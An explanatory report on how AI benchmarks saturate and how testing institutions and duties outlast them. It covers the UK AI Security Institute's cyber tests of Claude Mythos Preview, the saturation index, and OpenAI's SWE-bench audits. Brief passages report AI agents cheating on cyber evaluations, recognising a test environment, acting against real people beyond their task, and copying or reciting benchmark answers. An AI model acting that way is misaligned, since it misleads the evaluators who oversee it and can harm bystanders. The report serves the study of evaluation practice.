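# Short-lived AI benchmarks and long-lived testing institutions

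## Tests, testing bodies and duties to test

Pre-deployment testing means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its public release. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations also test some of them. They mostly look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, matter most here. Much of the testing relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare models on the same tasks.

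Benchmarks wear out, often within a year or two. Models improve until the best ones all score near the top of a benchmark and its scores no longer distinguish them, which evaluators call saturation. The organisations that run the tests, and the laws and promises that require testing, have to last longer because new models keep arriving. It is hard to judge whether they can, or whether an institution that outlives its tests still serves its original purpose, while the phrase "AI safety testing" covers three separate things: a test, the body that runs it, and the duty to run it.

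### One model, three layers

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested it on a simulated corporate network. The simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

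The Last Ones is a test, while the institute is a testing body. Since November 2023, when it was founded, the institute has used several generations of cyber test. It began with questions put to a chatbot, then moved to "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of data in a target computer, and later to whole simulated networks.

The duty to test rests here on voluntary commitments. At the first global AI safety summit in 2023, several companies committed to government evaluation of their models, according to the British trade association techUK (2024). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies setting out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four later signatories and twelve companies, including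 Anthropic, with a published policy. A promise to let a government evaluate models applies whichever simulation the government runs.

Within about a month, the tests had begun to saturate, while the AI Security Institute and the promises behind it had not changed. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recorded that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's only other simulated network in 3 of 10. On a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, it solved the six longest every time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* described the institute's whole test environment as saturated. That is fair for the shorter tasks but a little strong for The Last Ones, which still separated Mythos Preview from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (3 of 10). The institute was by then building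 harder tests.

### How a pre-deployment test works

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how the institute does much of its work before connecting the model. Release dates leave little time, so it designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the form of its report in advance.

Next the developer grants access. For a good test, testers want a version of the model without the safeguards that the public version will have. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides what the model could do for somebody who found a way round it. Testers also want to be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists both among the things outside evaluators need, together with enough time. It suggests access through a controlled interface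 when running the model on a tester's own machines might let it leak.

Then the testers run the tasks, cheap ones first. The institute's 2024 scheme had three tiers, which it presented as an aim and not yet as settled practice:

- Automated question sets and tasks take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If those suggest a jump in a dangerous area, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the model's safeguards.
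- If the findings still look worrying, specialists probe the model at length. The institute may also run studies that compare what people can do with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. This can take several weeks.

Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers push the model. Mythos Preview was still improving on the simulated networks when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. So a score is better read as a lower bound on a model's ability than as a measurement of it.

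Finally, the testers report to the developer, ideally before release. The developer's safety framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The developer then decides whether to release the model as planned, add protections, restrict the model to a few customers or hold it back. The institute does not certify anything, and in 2024 it considered the science too young for an outside test to establish that a model is safe.

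Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release. The company gave it to selected partners instead. The British test results are consistent with that decision, but this does not prove that they caused it.

### The pacing objection

The worry that rules cannot keep up with technology is much older than AI benchmarks. In a classic 1980 argument, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described it as a dilemma about timing. While a technology is young and easy to steer, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify steering it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote and reassess this argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

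Lawyers call their version of this the "pacing problem". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gathers the arguments that it exists. Legislators write rules for a technology as it is at the time, and the technology then changes until the rules no longer fit. Meanwhile, legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to revise what they wrote.

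One of the book's examples comes from air pollution. In 1990 the US Congress imposed a series of increasingly tough requirements on areas with too much ozone and tied them to the ozone standard then in force, an average of 0.12 parts per million over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the way of measuring it. The requirements no longer made sense under the new standard, and years of litigation followed.

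The AI equivalent would be a law, passed in early 2026, that let companies release any model unable to finish The Last Ones. By May the law would have been blocking models because they could complete an attack on an undefended toy network, and legislators would have had to pass a new law to change the simulation. The AI Security Institute acknowledged more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems.

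### Leaving the tests out of the rule

The ozone case also answers the objection, at least in part. Congress had written both an instruction to review the standard and a provision containing a specific number. The instruction worked, though slowly, but the provision with the number failed. A rule that requires testing and leaves the choice of tests to experts has no such number to become outdated. Experts can quickly replace one simulation with another without changing the duty to test.

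Marchant and colleagues collected several remedies of this kind: general principles in place of detailed rules, scheduled reviews, and free-standing institutions with a narrow remit. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can later correct, and keeping options open. In 2023 the UK government similarly suggested that companies define unacceptable risks by their outcomes, attach specific observations to them, and keep revising the observations. It doubted that any list of tests fixed in advance would catch every risk reliably.

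However, Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge's remedies also included reducing the dogmatism of experts. An open-ended duty to test is in tension with that remedy because it lets those same experts choose what to measure.

Critics can press two objections a good deal harder than that.

A duty to test can last longer than any valid test. Until April 2026, a developer could cite The Last Ones, a test on a simulated network, as evidence that its model could not take over even a weakly defended network unaided. This made it a rule-out test, one that shows a model lacks a dangerous ability, and such a test stops working once models pass it. Passing also doesn't show that a model could take over a well-defended network, because the simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview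 would succeed against a well-defended target. Developers had lost their earlier evidence of safety, and no equally clear evidence had replaced it.

Evaluators then need harder tests, which cost more because somebody has to pay skilled people to attempt long tasks to find out how difficult they are. The AI Security Institute had only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. It was keeping the shorter tasks usable by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens each. The limit makes models comparable over time. Without it, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate its main measure.

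The models' behaviour also makes testing harder. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, includes a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An April entry describes an AI agent that identified the institute by name from inside a closed test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so even a difficult test can give misleading results.

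Experts may therefore be unable to build the next valid test in time, or at all. Compliance would not reveal the failure, because a developer could meet the duty in full by running last year's test and publishing the score. Loose wording keeps the duty from becoming outdated, but it also means that nobody could say when a developer had broken it. On this view, an open-ended duty may be worse than an outdated law, because everybody can see when a law is outdated.

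The other objection is that institutions may be the fragile part. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That goodwill weakened in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration then backed down, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a British newspaper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

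A pre-deployment test may take only two or three weeks, so a seventeen-day gap can cover the entire testing period. No benchmark had failed, and better tests would not have prevented the request, which came from a government that the institute does not answer to, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, conclude that it should build up work that does not depend on early access.

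### Four questions to ask of any testing arrangement

Both objections would be hard to assess by checking whether a testing body still exists. Public bodies go on existing for all sorts of reasons, including budgets already agreed and the embarrassment of closing them. A promise with no end date lasts by default. Four questions get closer to what matters:

1. Did the body or the duty continue?
2. Did the testers keep their access to models?
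3. Did somebody replace worn-out tests in time?
4. Could the results still change a decision about release?

The first question is the easiest to answer and the least informative, because whether a body has kept its name matters much less than whether its work continues. Access counts only if testers get the right version of the model early enough to finish the tests. A replacement benchmark is "in time" only if it is ready before the release that depends on it. A better benchmark that arrives three months after a model is useful only for the next one.

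The last question is the hardest to answer, because a developer's reasons are mostly private and a test that raises no alarm has no visible effect on a decision. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent frontier models crossed thresholds concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this triggered stronger protections under their developers' own frameworks. A result counts if a different one would have led the developer to act differently, even if it didn't stop a release.

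The answers can differ sharply for one body at one moment. In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and only on 1 October did it announce, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluation work. The White House request became public on 24 September. For some days at the end of September, the institute had its staff, premises and mandate, but its most serious cyber tests were only just coming back into use and the American government was asking developers not to send it anything new to test.

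## How quickly AI benchmarks wear out

A testing body may have less than two years to replace a benchmark before it wears out. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 42.9%.

The researchers began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from major developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those with at least five appearances, clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The sample therefore leans towards popular benchmarks, but this matters little here because those are the ones people use to make decisions.

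The researchers count a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are both statistically alike and close to its ceiling, the highest score that models can realistically reach. If the scores are alike but far below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can become informative again, because a new training method may let some models solve questions that none could solve before. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, so a benchmark on which all the top models beat experts is not saturated if their scores still differ.

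### How the saturation index works

The index compares the best model with the fifth best. The first step is to estimate how large a gap between their scores could arise by chance, given that a test contains only a limited number of questions. This is the standard error of the gap:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, and m is an "effective" number of questions, which the researchers set at the square root of the real number. Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives R, and the index is:

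S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means more saturation. The researchers call 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

For a benchmark with 400 questions, m is 20. If the best model scores 60% and the fifth-best scores 30%, the standard error is 0.15, R is 2 and S is about 0.02. If the scores a year later are 95% and 92%, the standard error falls to about 0.078, R falls to about 0.39 and S rises to about 0.86, which counts as high saturation.

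Benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and without an adjustment such as the square root, the largest would rarely register as saturated. But the square root also means that scores must differ a lot before the index separates models. In the first example, a gap of 30 percentage points is barely significant by the usual statistical test. If all 400 questions counted in the second example, S would be about 0.05 instead of 0.86, and the label would change from "high" to "low".

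Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices affect their results. When they counted every question, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label. So their evidence about which benchmarks have worn out most is fairly solid, but the headline figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on one setting.

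The formula also leaves out half of the definition, because it doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling. Two models that score 31% and 30% on the 400-question test would get an S above 0.99. LiveBench, a real benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 although its top score is about 79%. The researchers interpret that case as stagnation. Some of the 29 may therefore still be useful.

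### What slows the wear

The study tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last, and most of them did poorly.

The saturated share rises from 42.9% among the newest benchmarks to 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Popularity did not reliably improve the prediction once they had accounted for age. For a testing body, the high share among the newest benchmarks probably matters more than the later increase, because it means many benchmarks are already saturated within two years.

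Benchmark size was the other steady predictor. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula includes the number of questions. With 10,000 questions instead of 400, scores of 95% and 92% would give an S of about 0.48. A longer test can detect smaller differences between models, but the extra questions do not make it harder.

Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference to how quickly benchmarks wore out, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) therefore go too far when they list private test sets among the myths about benchmark longevity in slides presenting the study. Benchmarks with open-ended answers lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones, in a much more even comparison of 31 with 28. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also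 16 months younger on average. Questions built from a template wore out about as fast as the rest.

Only expert authorship seemed to slow saturation. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and the researchers named ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, as one that had resisted saturation. It has since become saturated. The score tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, list five models between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and the same five between 89% and 95% on the second.

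### Three score histories

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and then tested on specialists in other fields. When it appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Its hardest 198 questions form a subset called GPQA Diamond. Experts score 81.3% on this subset, according to LabIndex, a benchmark summary site. By late 2025 the best model had reached 87.7%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%. Vals AI, a testing company that publishes a *GPQA Diamond* page, has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

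Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, they reported a best score of 8%. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, or 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 74.2% with tools. So a small part of the rise since 2025 comes from letting models use tools.

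FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The best score was 2% at the start of 2025, or 24% once OpenAI's o3 arrived, and 40.7% at the end of that year (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). On Tier 4, the hardest part, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set a record of only 10% (Epoch AI, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*), and GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4.

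The table below shows the index values for these benchmarks, calculated from published scores. The 2026 rows use the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic list, so several models from one company appear among the top five.

| Benchmark | Questions | First and fifth scores | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, late 2025 | 198 | 87.7%, 82.9% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2026 | 198 | 96.0%, 93.7% | 0.28 | 0.93 |
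| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, November 2026 | 2,500 | 74.2%, 63.6% | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | 41 | 97.6%, 73.2% | 1.32 | 0.18 |

The result for Humanity's Last Exam is believable, because the best models' scores are still well apart and a quarter of the marks remain to be gained. The index also rates Tier 4 as the least saturated benchmark, which is odd because the top score of 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41. Tier 4 still ranks the weaker models, but it can measure almost no further improvement in the strongest one. The strongest model is usually the one that matters in pre-deployment testing, so a testing body that relied on this index would learn too late that the benchmark was saturated.

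Scores can also jump with very little warning. On ARC-AGI-3, a later version made of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% (on slightly altered settings), while the next-best model in OpenAI's table scored 30.2%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) repeats the advice that frontier models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. A low starting score leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't determine how long the benchmark will last. FrontierMath started at 2% and lasted about 20 months, no longer than GPQA, which started near 39%.

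### Contaminated and faulty benchmarks

Saturation describes the pattern of scores, regardless of what produced them. Contamination and faulty questions are reasons to doubt the scores' accuracy, since contamination tends to raise scores and faulty questions tend to lower them.

Contamination raises scores, so a benchmark can look solved before models have the ability it is supposed to measure. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. The most direct check is to test models on new questions. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original but 39.0% on a version OpenAI later built from flaws of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5%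 to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

LiveBench shows the limits of this remedy. Its makers replace questions to stay ahead of contamination, and the top models bunched together anyway.

FrontierMath is a more awkward case because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the company owns 300 of the questions and can see all of those except a holdout set of 50. On Tier 4, it had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, and such training is unlikely to fully explain a near-perfect score. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems. If OpenAI can still see no more than 28 of them, at least 13 are hidden from it, and a model that missed only one problem must have solved at least 12 of those.

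Faulty questions usually lower scores, because a model that reasons correctly fails to match a wrong answer key. When Epoch AI first checked a random sample of FrontierMath problems, it found errors in about 1 in 20. At the time of its later article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set.

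The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models largely unchanged, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors would therefore have mattered little for comparing models, but more for a rule tied to a particular score. If a third of the answers were fatally wrong, a flawless mathematician might have scored only about 67%, and a capability threshold set at 80% might never have triggered.

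GPQA has a milder form of the same problem. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid. A model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 94%, since each question offers four answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, a difference of four questions. Differences that small probably depend as much on quirks of the answer key as on knowledge of chemistry or physics.

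Contamination and faults can also occur together, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues found more saturation in the 40 benchmarks with documented problems than in the 20 without, but the first group was also about 20 months older. Older benchmarks have had more time to become saturated and to attract critics, so the comparison doesn't show which came first.

### Where tests still have room

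For years, makers of reasoning benchmarks used text-only tasks that a computer could grade, that experts could finish within several hours, and that experts did better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared this combination obsolete and proposed dropping at least one of the requirements.

Dropping the text-only rule is the option that takes the least work. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored about 40% on a task that people seem to finish in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still build a useful test of this kind in a week. It also counted ARC-AGI and other game-based benchmarks in this group, and by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3.

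Evaluators can also set much longer tasks, such as a run of card games in which a player has to learn from earlier rounds, or a very large software project. Epoch AI and the outside evaluator METR built a benchmark of large software projects called MirrorCode. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and from watching it run, without seeing the source code. The programs range from simple utilities to ones of about 100,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, says in Epoch AI's podcast transcript *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. One of the solved programs originally had 16,000 lines, and Adamczewski guessed that an unaided engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it.

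A third route is to accept answers that no computer can grade. The judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch AI would like to see more benchmarks borrow existing human judging, for instance from scientific conferences, law reviews and short-story prizes. Human graders already score the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Their time costs money, but a benchmark with a few large tasks needs far fewer gradings than one with a thousand short questions.

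Finally, evaluators can test for abilities beyond those of humans, using unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check, or tasks with no top score, such as making a program run faster. Each attempt is expensive. In its test on open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, Epoch AI allows each model $300 and 72 hours per problem. A tester with two or three weeks before a release could finish such a test by running many attempts at once, but would have little time to repeat any that went wrong.

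Building such tests is even slower and more expensive. The podcast's host mentioned costs of millions of dollars for an ambitious benchmark. Adamczewski and Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, think benchmarks will remain worth the money, because their results become more valuable as models become more powerful. They worry a little more about time, since models may improve faster than people can write tasks. Burnham suggests releasing a few hard tasks early and expanding the set only if models fail them. Adamczewski adds that AI now speeds up the technical work, perhaps by a factor of two, though he has little confidence in that number.

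Their case is persuasive for a research group, which can abandon a benchmark that turns out too easy and try another idea. A government institute with a model arriving next month has less freedom, because it needs a working test in a particular area, such as biology or hacking, and can't substitute a test of something else, such as an IKEA puzzle.

### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

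Burnham also rejects the idea that saturation is a failure, because people learn something definite about what models can do even when those models max out a benchmark on the day it appears. Akhtar and colleagues agree when the test is valid, since near-perfect scores then mean that models have mastered the task. On that reading, the saturation of GPQA shows that AI can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level.

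This is especially important for tests of dangerous abilities. A pass on a valid rule-out test is good evidence that a model has the ability. If a developer has specified in its safety framework what follows from a pass, it can act on that evidence without waiting for a harder benchmark. It will need the harder benchmark to measure how much further the ability has grown in the next model.

It is harder to say how much a pass implies outside the test. Adamczewski admits that in 2020 he would have expected a model scoring 50% on GPQA to change the economy far more than such models did. Burnham advises reading results narrowly, as evidence about tasks like the ones in the test.

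A contaminated or badly built benchmark does not support even the narrow reading. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because people then believe that a question about AI's abilities is settled when it is still open. They think fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable to this problem. The full study recommends that designers decide at the outset when to revise or retire a benchmark, and that leaderboards publish the uncertainty in their scores alongside the scores.

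## Three coding tests under one safety framework

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI used three successive versions of one coding benchmark. Throughout that period, the Preparedness Framework, a safety policy OpenAI first published in December 2023, required the company to keep measuring what its models could do. Coding is relevant to the framework because a model that can do a software engineer's work alone may also be able to operate without supervision or speed up AI research.

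### How a bug report becomes a test

The original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. For each task, a model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. It can't see the tests that will grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the original repair. Others pass both before and after it, and are included to catch edits that break something else. The model gets credit only if its code passes all of them.

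OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a straightforward example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user had reported that a function crashed when given the formula (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test gives the function the same formula and checks that it returns the right expression, so any working fix passes, however the model wrote it.

Many tasks were less fair. In one, the report said that a function ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording, which the project's programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and removed the 68.3% to which at least one reviewer seriously objected. In August 2024, OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and the score of OpenAI's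 GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

OpenAI did this work for its Preparedness Framework, which used SWE-bench as one of several tests to track the "Medium" level of a risk category called Model Autonomy. The company worried that unfair tests made models look weaker than they were. In a test of dangerous capabilities, that kind of error can hide that a model has crossed a threshold.

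### Why OpenAI dropped Verified

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the benchmark.

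The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. A task from the code checker Pylint, for instance, required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

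Some reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, misreported 59.4% of the audited problems as 59.4% of the benchmark. The figure amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with. If none of those 82 can be solved fairly, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%, only three points above the record.

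OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the task had not mentioned. Those 31 tasks are worth about six percentage points, and OpenAI advertised a score of 80% for GPT-5.2 at launch, AI News reported.

To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited the repair, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not leaked them. The examples are convincing, but OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised, so the effect on scores remains unclear.

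Because the benchmark has both faults, nobody can work out a model's real ability from its score without knowing the size of each. The contamination should not have surprised OpenAI, which warned when it launched Verified that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. It kept reporting the scores for roughly another 18 months.

### Pro lasted a few months

As a stopgap, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that has 731 public tasks in four programming languages and comes from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. OpenAI's February announcement describes no comparable check of Pro's hidden tests.

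That check came later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI examined in two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. In one broken task, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

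By OpenAI's own counts, known faults affected a larger share of Pro than of Verified, the benchmark it replaced. The comparison is a bit unfair to Pro, because OpenAI screened all of Pro but only the harder part of Verified. The Pro audit also counted tests that were too lenient, which had no category of their own in the first audit. Without those, about a quarter of Pro was still broken.

The top score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 tasks, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lenient tests could explain at most 30 of these passes by the agents' count, or 69 by the engineers'. That leaves at least 26 or 36 tasks, respectively, that the model passed despite misleading instructions or unfair tests. It may have guessed well, remembered the answers or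 copied them.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, found that models could copy the real repair from a project's stored history or from the internet. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its staff closed both routes and warns that stronger models might find others. CAIS also found that scores depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with a bare command line and 52.1% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

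Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder's report on OpenAI's retraction describes the removal as already done, so the retraction came after mid-June. By 3 September, Pro was missing from the coding scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore recommended Pro as a coding test for probably four to six months.

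OpenAI named no successor, but it asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, instead of tasks taken from old projects. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. OpenAI's September table included DeepSWE, two other outside benchmarks (Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode), and an internal set of tasks about moving databases.

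DeepSWE may not last long either, since four of the six models in that table scored between 72.7% and 74.1% on it. The same six scored between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came second on DeepSWE and last on Terminal-Bench, so a safety team that used only one of these tests could judge the model very differently depending on which it chose.

### The framework changed too

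In the first version of the framework, OpenAI assigned a dedicated team to run evaluations and report regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. According to Fortune (2025), the company said at the time that it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. A model could therefore reach Medium, the level that SWE-bench helped to track, and still be released.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect in April 2025. It broke up the Model Autonomy category and made AI self-improvement a category of its own. A model reaches the "High" level in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024, and the definition includes no benchmark or score.

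To decide whether a new frontier model meets that definition, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the results with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as probing by experts. It is meant to consider how sound the tests are. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

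The new version loosened the rules on releases. OpenAI could now release a High model once it judged the safeguards sufficient. It could also relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly, stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Fortune reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes.

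Because the policy contained no coding benchmark, OpenAI could drop Verified and then Pro without amending it. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the scores counted. OpenAI linked its coding tests to the framework in both audits, but it didn't name any decision that a SWE-bench score had changed.

By September 2026 OpenAI was using other evidence to judge self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests, none from the SWE-bench family, that the company had introduced with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had set aside one older test because it was close to saturation and another because models could not solve some of its problems under the test conditions.

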